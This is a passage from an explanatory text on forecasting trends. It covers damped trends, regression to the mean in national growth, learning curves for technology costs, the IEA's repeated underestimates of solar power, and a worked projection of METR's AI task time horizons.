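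These halving methods damp a long-run trend, so their success also supports using long estimation windows. But a fixed rule that works well on average across 23,000 series can work badly for a particular one. Growth at half the twenty-year rate would take the index to only about 218 in five years, which seems too low given that it gained 70 points in the past five. The ranking of methods also changes with the data. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* found that Robust Trend was the best of the methods compared on a set of fairly uniform telecommunications series, but did worse than damped smoothing on the mixed series of the first competition.

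### Regression to the mean in national growth

National economies provide a more specific test because forecasters often expect fast-growing countries to keep growing fast. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2013), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers studied how often fast growth continues. They used the Penn World Tables, a database of national accounts, to calculate each country's growth in GDP per head by decade from 1950 to 2010. The earliest comparison covered 66 countries and the latest covered 142.

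The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next was 0.34 to 0.36 for the first four pairs of decades and 0.24 for the last pair. For decades separated by another decade, it was 0.08 to 0.28. Averaging growth over longer periods didn't help much, since the correlation between adjacent twenty-year periods was 0.26 to 0.46.

Unusually fast growth tends to fade because of regression to the mean. A decade's growth rate reflects some lasting features of a country and some temporary ones, such as a commodity boom or recovery from a war. The fastest-growing countries in any decade tend to have benefited from both, and only the lasting part carries over. Pritchett and Summers estimated that about 0.3 of a country's difference from the average carried over to the next decade. At that rate, a country that grew 4 points faster than average would be expected to grow about 1.2 points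 faster in the following decade. Damping with φ = 0.8 has roughly the same effect, retaining 36% of the excess growth over ten years. In the country estimate, though, the excess is measured from a world average of about 2% a year.

They applied this to China and India, adding a term for each country's income because poorer countries may catch up. China's GDP per head grew by 9.7% a year in 2000–10. The regression predicted 5.0% a year for 2013–23 and 3.3% for the decade after. For India, which grew by 6.0% a year in 2000–10, it predicted 4.2% and then 3.9%. If both countries kept growing at their old rates, their combined output in 2033 would be $42 trillion higher than in the average of the regression scenarios. They described even 7% growth in China for twenty years as two standard deviations above their prediction.

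The first of those decades is now over. The table compares the projections with the growth reported in the two countries' national accounts. The comparison is approximate because the statistics offices keep revising the accounts.

| GDP per head, % a year | 2000–10 rate | Pritchett and Summers, 2013–23 | OECD forecast, 2011–30 | Outcome, 2013–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9.7 | 5.0 | 6.6 | about 5.6 |
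| India | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.7 | a little under 5 |

Both countries grew faster than the regression predicted, but its forecasts were much closer than the old rates were. This is modest support, since it covers only two countries over one decade, with a pandemic in the middle. The rule would also have failed badly for China earlier. China's growth sped up in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, and a forecast of a return towards 2% at either point would have been far too low for decades.

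Pritchett and Summers also found that growth in developing countries tends to change in sudden jumps. This fits interpreting φ as the chance that a trend survives another period. They therefore advised forecasters to consider a much wider range of outcomes for China, and wrote that their analysis did not show that a sharp slowdown was inevitable.

### Official growth forecasts

Pritchett and Summers argued that economic forecasts "invariably extrapolate recent growth". The OECD figures in the table partly support this claim. The forecast for China included a slowdown, but it assumed that about 60% of the gap between the country's growth rate and the 2% world average would remain, twice what the historical data would justify. The forecast for India was for faster growth than in the previous decade.

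The International Monetary Fund's forecasts for three to five years ahead show a different pattern. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reviewed those made for 180 countries over 1990–2011 and gave two examples of errors: the forecasts were on average too low for China and too high for Italy. These errors are consistent with leaning too far towards a normal growth rate, which would make forecasts too low for fast-growing countries and too high for slow-growing ones. Leaning too far towards recent growth would produce the opposite errors. But two examples can't settle the matter, and the review didn't compare the forecasts with each country's recent growth.

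More generally, predicted growth was too high on average for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the countries, although the bias was statistically significant in only 20 to 30% of them. The average bias was between 0.14 and 0.76 percentage points a year, depending on the horizon and the method of calculation. The evaluators attributed the bias largely to a failure to predict crises and deep recessions.

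That failure can bias a forecast even if the forecaster has the normal rate right. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in ordinary years, but one year in ten brings a crisis that reduces growth by 6 points. Its average growth is 2.4%. A forecaster who projects 3% every year will usually be right, but will be 0.6 points too high on average. For a medium-term forecast, the normal rate should therefore be an average that includes the bad years.

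The Fund's estimate of normal growth also depends partly on recent growth. Its economists estimate potential output, the level to which an economy should return once temporary shocks have passed, and they revise these estimates as new data arrive. The Fund put US potential growth for 1998 at 2.3% in spring 1998, 4.3% in spring 2010 and 3.5% two years later. A forecast that returns to a "trend rate" can therefore still contain a good deal of extrapolation. Even so, the Fund's medium-term forecasts were clearly more accurate than "no change" forecasts, though slightly less accurate than those of private forecasters.

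### Ceilings

Growth can also slow because the series is approaching a ceiling. A market runs out of new customers, for example, or a machine approaches a physical limit. The usual model is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve whose percentage growth rate at any time is

r × (1 − y/K)

where y is the current value, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when y is very small. At 5% of the ceiling, growth has lost only a twentieth of its original rate. At 50%, it has lost half, and the curve bends from speeding up to slowing down.

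Before the bend, the data contain very little information about K. The four curves below all pass through 1 ten years ago and 10 today.

| Ceiling | Five years ago | Today | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.33 | 10 | 23 | 38 | 49 |
| 200 | 3.20 | 10 | 29 | 71 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 3.17 | 10 | 31 | 93 | 507 |
| None (exponential) | 3.16 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |

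The curve with a ceiling of 200 and the curve with no ceiling are furthest apart five years ago, where they differ by just over 1%. Measurement error of a few per cent would hide that difference. Fitting software will still report a best estimate of the ceiling, K, but small errors in the latest observations can change it greatly. Two or three years of slow growth can make a distant ceiling look close, while a similar run of fast growth can make it look as if there is no ceiling.

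The height of a distant ceiling matters little in medium-term forecasts. Five years ahead, ceilings of 200 and 1,000 give forecasts of 29 and 31. The forecasts diverge by ten years, and a forecaster then needs evidence from outside the series to estimate the ceiling, such as the number of possible buyers or the supply of a material. The spread of new technologies, which often follows an S-curve, also provides evidence.

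A damped trend in points a year is a poor substitute for an S-curve before the halfway point, because damping makes each increase smaller than the last from the first period, while the increases on an S-curve are still growing. Damping the percentage growth rate is more suitable. Castle, Doornik and Hendry made a similar choice by working with logarithms, which their rule selected for about 97% of the yearly series in the fourth competition.

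### The case for conservative forecasts

In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) argued that all forecasters should be conservative, meaning that their forecasts should be consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They derived 28 guidelines from this rule and found 105 papers with relevant experimental comparisons, 102 of which supported the guidelines. In a reply to critics, *Golden Rule of Forecasting Rearticulated* (2015), they estimated that breaking a single guideline typically increases forecast error by 44%.

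The four guidelines on trends recommend damping them when a series is variable or unstable, when its trend conflicts with known causes, when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record, and when the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions. The argument for all four is that the forecaster has less reason than usual to trust the trend. Damping limits the error if the trend ends, and adds little error if it continues for only a short time.

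The 44% figure also covers guidelines on many other subjects, so it isn't an estimate of the benefit of damping. Another commentary, *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), accepted the main ideas but said the rule was aimed at the "average" situation. This limitation seems more important for someone forecasting under unusual conditions. A forecast that is conservative in this sense can still predict large changes, as a modest one can.

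Gardner supported the rule in general and agreed with damping unstable series, but he had reservations about the other three trend guidelines. He thought forecasters would struggle to detect a change in causes in real time. He also considered it too cautious to damp heavily just because the record is short. He had forecast redemptions of frequent-flyer miles, where airline mergers and new rules often made most of the old data irrelevant, yet he still had strong reasons to expect growth.

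He disagreed most sharply with the guideline to damp a short-term trend towards the long-term one. He knew of no evidence for it, and pointed out that every lasting change of trend first appears as a short-term departure. If a product's sales flatten after years of growth, damping makes the forecast too high. Pritchett and Summers' growth data offer some support for the guideline, but they show countries' growth rates moving towards a world average, which may be far from a country's own long-run rate.

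### When damping fails

Damping does worst when the trend is strong and steady. The first M competition included a commercial system that damped every series according to its noise. Its median error was generally the best, but its mean error was poor because some of its errors were extremely large. On series with a strong trend, its forecasts fell well below the data at long horizons. The official projections that repeatedly showed birth rates and solar power levelling off made the same kind of error. The error recurred because each new projection restarted the damping from the latest value.

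Growth that feeds on itself is even harder to forecast. If a larger network attracts new users faster, or a firm reinvests its profits in more capacity, the growth rate can rise with the level, and even an undamped trend will be too low. Castle and colleagues simulated something similar. Their halved-trend method had an average error of 14.4% over six years on artificial series designed to resemble the yearly ones in the competition. When they changed one setting slightly so that growth sped up as the series rose, the error nearly doubled, to 28.0%. The error of their more flexible method, which also damps the trend, rose from 13.9% to 20.8%. They noted that the changed setting doesn't match the competition data. A forecaster therefore needs specific evidence of such a feedback before assuming one, and even a real feedback will eventually meet a limit.

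Damping can also fail when growth comes from a rising input whose future is partly known. Suppose a factory's output has grown by 40% a year because it has added 30% more machines each year and gets 7.7% more from each machine. It has ordered enough machines to keep expanding at this rate for three more years and has no plans to add more after that. If productivity keeps improving at the same rate, output will be 2.7 times today's level in three years and 4.6 times in ten. Damping the 40% growth rate with φ = 0.9 gives 2.3 times in three years, which is too low, and 7.2 times in ten, which is too high. Changing φ can improve one of these forecasts only by making the other worse. It's better to forecast the number of machines and their productivity separately, using the order book for the years it covers.

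## Slow structural trends in the cost and spread of technologies

An emerging trend, such as the spread of a new technology that has 1% of a market, barely affects the totals at first, so a forecaster who ignores it will be roughly right for a while. How long depends on how fast the technology's share grows, which often depends on its cost. The cost of some technologies has fallen steadily for decades.

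### When a small share starts to matter

A market share is easiest to project through its odds, meaning the new technology's sales divided by all other sales. A share of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99. If the odds grow by a fraction g each year, then after t years they are

odds today × (1 + g)^t

and the share is odds/(1 + odds). This produces an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Projecting the share itself at 40% a year would take it past 100% within 14 years.

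| Growth in the odds | Share in 5 years | Share in 10 years | Share in 15 years | Years to reach half the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 3% | 9% | 22% | 20.6 |
| 40% a year | 5% | 23% | 61% | 13.7 |
| 55% a year | 8% | 45% | 88% | 10.5 |

At 40% a year, a forecast that the old technology will keep 99% of the market is 4 percentage points too high in five years and 22 too high in ten. That forecast is accurate enough for many five-year decisions, but it fails at ten years.

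Makers of the old technology may start losing sales sooner than the market shares suggest. Suppose the whole market grows by 2% a year. Sales of the old technology peak after about five and a half years, when the new technology has only 6% of the market, because the new technology's sales then start to grow by more each year than the whole market does. In ten years, sales of the old technology are 5% lower than today, while a forecaster who projected 2% growth would expect them to be 22% higher.

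Uncertainty about the growth rate matters much more at ten years than at five. Growth of 25% or 55% a year leads to a share of 3% or 8% after five years, but 9% or 45% after ten. Solar power's share of the world's electricity rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024, so its odds (its share divided by the share of all other sources) grew by roughly 24% a year. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes that the spread of small, modular technologies such as solar panels and heat pumps is particularly hard to project, because it depends on non-technical conditions that vary between countries and because there are few past data to learn from early on.

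### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the rule that a technology's cost falls at a steady rate over time:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−μt)

With μ = 0.10, the cost falls by 9.5% a year. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, relates cost to experience instead, measured by all the units ever produced:

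cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w = 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%, however long it takes. A graph of this relationship is called an experience curve or learning curve.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology, using 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. One of the rules, Goddard's, relates cost to yearly output and so reflects economies of scale. The researchers tested each rule by hindcasting, which meant fitting it to the data before a past date and comparing its forecasts with later costs.

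Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was left out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so a forecaster probably learns more from checking how regular a technology's progress has been than from choosing between Wright's and Moore's laws.

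Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's law and Wright's law are so hard to tell apart. If cost falls at a steady rate μ and cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law holds automatically, with exponent w = μ/r. Nagy and colleagues measured all three numbers separately for each technology and found that they fitted this formula closely.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies. They based the Wright's law forecasts on actual later output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, yet these forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. This is because cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years and usually rises so steadily that it adds little information beyond the date. However, Alberth (2008) had found experience curves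 vastly superior.

In Lafond and colleagues' data for solar panels, cumulative output grew by about 37% a year and each doubling cut the price by 23%. At those rates, Wright's law and Moore's law both predict that prices will fall by about 11% a year. If growth in cumulative output dropped to 10% a year, Wright's law would predict a fall of 30% over ten years, while Moore's law would still predict 70%.

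Moore's law predicts costs from time, while Wright's law predicts them from cumulative production. Which forecast is closer depends on whether production itself lowers costs, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Workers and engineers do learn by making things, but lower prices also raise sales, which would produce the same correlation between production and cost. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and colleagues in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. If output is likely to keep growing at its usual pace, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate. If a new subsidy or a shortage is about to change output, the forecaster needs Wright's law, and the difference between the two forecasts roughly measures the uncertainty about whether production lowers costs.

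### How far off cost forecasts are

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong a projected cost could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, like the changes in the invented index. If the yearly noise has a standard deviation of σ and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has a variance of

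σ²(τ + τ²/m)

As with the index, the first term comes from future noise and the second from error in the estimated drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the forecast error comes from error in the estimated drift.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each year in each series, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast every later year available, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own recent volatility so they could pool steady products such as milk with fast-changing ones such as transistors.

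Estimating σ from only five changes also makes the errors look larger relative to the estimated noise. Measured this way, the expected squared error is (m−1)/(m−3) times the value the formula gives, or twice as large for m = 5. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but even after the researchers allowed for the small sample, the squared errors were about twice the predicted size at every horizon.

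They attributed the gap to correlated noise. The formula assumes that a lucky year says nothing about the next one, but in their data a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Good and bad years then cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond modelled this by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the following year. Over long horizons with plenty of data, as Lafond and colleagues later showed, this multiplies the variance by approximately

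(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

A value of θ = 0.63 fit the forecast errors well and multiplies the variance by 1.9. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. The higher value may therefore also be compensating for something else the model omits, such as changes in the drift. It is still the safer choice for setting a range because it is based on the size of actual forecast errors.

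Farmer and Lafond's own example was the price of solar modules, the panels without the wiring and installation. In 2013 a module cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. The previous 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15. For 2023, ten years ahead, the central forecast is 82 × e^(−1), or 30 cents. Without correlated noise, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. Two standard deviations are a factor of 2.95 in either direction, so the range is 10 to 89 cents. The table adds two other years, and its last column uses their full formula for correlated noise.

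| Year | Central forecast, cents per watt | 95% range, independent noise | 95% range, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 | 24–102 | 19–128 |
| 2023 | 30 | 10–89 | 7–129 |
| 2030 | 15 | 3–69 | 2–118 |

The chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 was about 5% with correlated noise, and would have been about 1% with independent noise.

Prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast. In 2024, Chinese manufacturers were exporting modules for around 10 cents a watt (about 7.5 cents in 2013 money). For that year, the method gives a central forecast of 27 cents, with a range of 9 to 86 cents for independent noise and 6 to 128 cents for correlated noise. Only the wider range contains the outcome. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 export price, set during a glut, may be lower than the average selling price used in the original data.

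Forecasts in the test also became more accurate as the researchers lengthened the estimation window from 4 to 16 changes. The improvement was roughly what a constant drift for each technology would produce. In the solar example, using only the last five changes would raise the bracketed term for a ten-year forecast from 13 to 30. Structural breaks do occur in these series, but they don't seem frequent or large enough for old data to make forecasts worse, as it can in economic series. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test windows longer than 16 changes.

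Around 2009, forecasters of solar power costs had to choose between two conflicting trends. Costs had risen for several years, partly because materials had become more expensive, but they had fallen over the longer period since 1977. Nagy and colleagues projected the long decline, forecasting that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030. Solar costs fell rapidly through the 2010s, so a forecast based on the recent rise would have got the direction wrong.

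In the pooled results, technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs, so a forecaster should give a wider range for a fast improver than for a slow one. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

The same method gives the probability that one technology will undercut another. Suppose a rival costs a third as much as solar and its price never changes. Solar's central forecast reaches the rival's price after about 11 years, because (ln 3)/0.10 ≈ 11. But with correlated noise, the chance that solar is cheaper is 10% after five years, 45% after ten, 66% after fifteen and 78% after twenty. A planner given only the 11-year figure would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in that date.

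### Expert estimates and energy models

Experts might forecast costs better than a trend extrapolated from past data, because they know about factories under construction and laboratory results that haven't yet affected prices. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* by comparing expert and model-based forecasts for six technologies with their costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water.

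The models used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, the models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

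Both methods were too pessimistic, and their central forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers thought new policies and market forces had sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are far from independent, and a model that allowed for errors shared between technologies would have given a wider range for their combined cost. The forecasts also covered no more than ten years, and the researchers cautioned against concluding that models beat experts everywhere.

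*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports a survey in which wind experts expected future costs about 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015. Despite such a large revision, experts may still be useful if they answer questions they know more about. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts assess how complex a design is and how much each project needs customising. The researchers then estimate future costs from the learning rates of similar technologies. In tests on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. The method could help with new technologies that have no cost record to extrapolate.

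Large energy models predicted the fall in solar costs less accurately than simple extrapolation did. Climate researchers compare policies using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and emissions. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a total fall of 23%, while costs actually fell by about 80%.

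These models often use Wright's law too, but modellers add limits on how fast a technology can spread and floors below which its cost can't fall. Without them, a model that factors in future savings may project solar panels being installed faster than anyone could build them. Way and colleagues showed that actual solar costs had already fallen below many of these floors, and they found no empirical evidence for any cost floors. They also noted that the models do better for established technologies such as fossil fuels, whose long-run price trend is roughly flat.

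Way and colleagues then used Wright's law to forecast the cost of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, estimating errors the same way Lafond and colleagues had. They compared a fast move away from fossil fuels, completed by around 2050, with an energy system that stays much as it is. The fast transition had about an 80% chance of being cheaper. Not counting any climate benefits, its expected saving was about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%.

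The forecasts depend on the researchers' own assumptions about how much of each technology the world installs. In the fast transition, solar, wind and batteries keep growing for about a decade at slightly less than their long-run rates. If Wright's law reflects only a correlation, installing more won't necessarily make them cheaper. The researchers repeated the analysis with Moore's law, under which costs fall regardless of output, and reached similar conclusions. Their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 was also wide, at roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

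*Clean technology cost projections* (2025), which compiles cost data for energy modellers, reports that many projections are still too high, particularly for solar power and batteries.

### Solar projections by the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. Its solar projections have become the standard example of an established institution missing an emerging trend. The figure from 2000 comes from a later article on Energy Bulletin, and those published between 2002 and 2010 come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) on Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism site. The later figures come from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025). A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of capacity.

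| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW of solar in total by 2020 | The world later added about this much in a single year |
| 2002–2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | About 600 GW added in 2024 |
| 2025 | Solar up 344% by 2035 | Not yet due |

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra's chart of these repeated restarts. After its first year, each projection amounts to a "no change" forecast for yearly additions. Yearly additions grew about 32% a year between 2015 and 2024, and at that rate a "no change" forecast is too low by a factor of four after five years.

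The 2025 projection is much less cautious. It forecasts a rise of 344% by 2035, or about 15% a year, which is still well below the 44% a year that Way and colleagues calculated for the previous three decades. Growth has to slow at some point, so the gap alone doesn't make the new projection wrong.

The agency defends these figures by saying they were never forecasts. Its main scenarios work out what would happen if governments carried out the policies they have already adopted or announced. According to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024), the agency means the scenarios to inform decisions, not to predict them. In the 2025 edition, the agency calls its more restrictive "current policies" scenario "not a forecast or a prediction", as quoted in Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* (2025).

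This defence is partly valid. If governments keep adding subsidies, installations will exceed those in a scenario that assumes no new subsidies, even if the modellers get everything else right. A scenario can also turn out wrong partly because it influenced policy.

It doesn't account for the errors in cost, though, because no assumption about future policy can explain an outdated starting cost. When the 2015 edition came out, the Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency, said solar costs had already fallen to the levels the agency assumed for 2025 to 2040, as pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015) reported. A scenario's label also does little to change how people use it. Unearthed noted that readers outside the renewables industry often took the agency's scenarios at face value.

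Companies that do sell forecasts made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected the world to add 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie expected yearly additions to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but they had already passed that level when the article appeared. Policy assumptions can therefore explain only part of the agency's record.

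A 2025 review of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarised, found that the agency's projections of overall energy demand had been largely accurate, while those for solar power had been far too low. A small, fast-growing source has little effect on total demand, so accurate projections of the total were no evidence that the agency would be right about solar.

### Where extrapolation fails

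Extrapolating an emerging trend can go just as badly wrong. In the same paper as their cost forecasts, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar energy's past growth and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity makes up only about a fifth of final energy use, so the extrapolation will be far too high, though the IEA scenario still looks too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that output departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does, and they gave no error range for this projection.

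Way and colleagues point out that nuclear power was spreading in the 1970s about as fast as solar and wind have recently, and then levelled off. A forecaster looking only at output would have had little warning. Costs were more informative, because nuclear power was getting more expensive, while solar, wind and batteries have become cheaper. Regulation can contribute to rising costs. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised the cost of both nuclear and coal power.

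Other costs have never fallen much. After adjusting for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of easily reached deposits. Oil companies have used carbon capture commercially for about 50 years, but Way and colleagues report that its cost hasn't declined.

Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and basic limits on efficiency among the reasons why costs might stop falling. For example, Farmer and Lafond note that a typical coal plant turns about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling its efficiency would only halve the fuel cost. The cost of solar modules has halved about every seven and a half years. Physical limits like these can be calculated in advance, whereas modellers mostly had to guess the cost floors in the energy models.

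A falling cost can also matter less as it falls, because it makes up a smaller share of the total. Suppose that modules make up half the cost of a solar system and get cheaper with a drift of −0.10, while the other half, such as labour and wiring, stays the same. The system then gets 3.7% cheaper a year over the first decade, but only 1.8% a year over the second. In practice, installation costs have fallen too, but more slowly than module prices.

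Forecasters can also disagree about which production experience lowers a technology's cost. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of electrolysers, found that projections can differ considerably at the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one design or region lowers costs in others. Suppose the world has built 10 units of a technology, including 1 of a new design, and then builds 10 more of the new design. If experience with any design lowers the cost of all of them, cumulative output has doubled, and a learning rate of 20% cuts the new design's cost by 20%. If only experience with the new design lowers its cost, the relevant output has grown elevenfold and the cost falls by 54%. Early cost data are unlikely to show which assumption is right.

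The historical tests over-represent technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies because costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record, but someone forecasting partway through wouldn't have known which to exclude. Most of the data also came from published studies of experience curves, which tend to cover products that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn that this probably creates a strong bias in the sample. Way and colleagues believe that the vast majority of technologies have costs that stay roughly constant.

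For a new technology, a forecaster should first ask whether its costs are really falling. If costs fall by an average of μ a year, with noise of σ that is independent from year to year, the average fall exceeds two standard errors after about (2σ/μ)² years. That is 9 years for solar modules, where μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.15, and about 20 years for magnesium, where μ is 0.04 and σ is 0.09 in Farmer and Lafond's data. Correlated noise would make both periods longer, so three years of falling costs are weak evidence that a technology's cost will keep falling for the next ten.

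## Combining the trends: a worked example from AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure of AI ability that has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2023 or 2024. At the start of 2026, anyone forecasting this measure had to decide how much weight to give the faster growth. Over the next 13 months, the long-run rate implied two doublings and the most recent rate implied four and a half, so the two forecasts for the end of that period differed by a factor of more than five.

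### The task time horizon

The task time horizon is the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

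log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, α rises with the system's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both sides of the equation are zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). If a system has a 50% horizon of five hours and β = 0.6, its 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter, or about one hour. METR (2026) cautions that a curve with only two parameters can't fit long and short tasks separately. A system that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

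The five hours in a five-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people, not the time the system spends working on its own. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The odds of success also vary between tasks of similar length, so they aren't even on every five-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had no background in the project, so their times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an experienced employee.

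*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons with a more flexible curve. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. They also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so some of the faster growth since 2023 may come from systems passing through this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

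The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through METR's calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

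### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The table shows the horizon's doubling time in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196, using old estimates before 2023 |
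| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems themselves hadn't changed. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The change in tasks was probably the main cause, but METR also switched to new testing software, whose effect it judged to be relatively small, and fitted the trend to a slightly different set of systems.

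Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. The end of 2026 was about 400 days away, so the projected horizon is 320 × 2^(400/d) minutes, where d is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 44 hours |
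| 89 days | 17-fold | 120 hours |

The old doubling time of 165 days would have given a middle projection of 29 hours, so the revision alone raised that projection by half. The starting value adds a similar amount of uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which would put even the slowest projection between 12 and 50 hours.

The three rates are not independent, because the systems released since 2024 count towards all of them. The 2024 start date also raises the problem of choosing a start after seeing where the chart bends, though there is an outside reason for it. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

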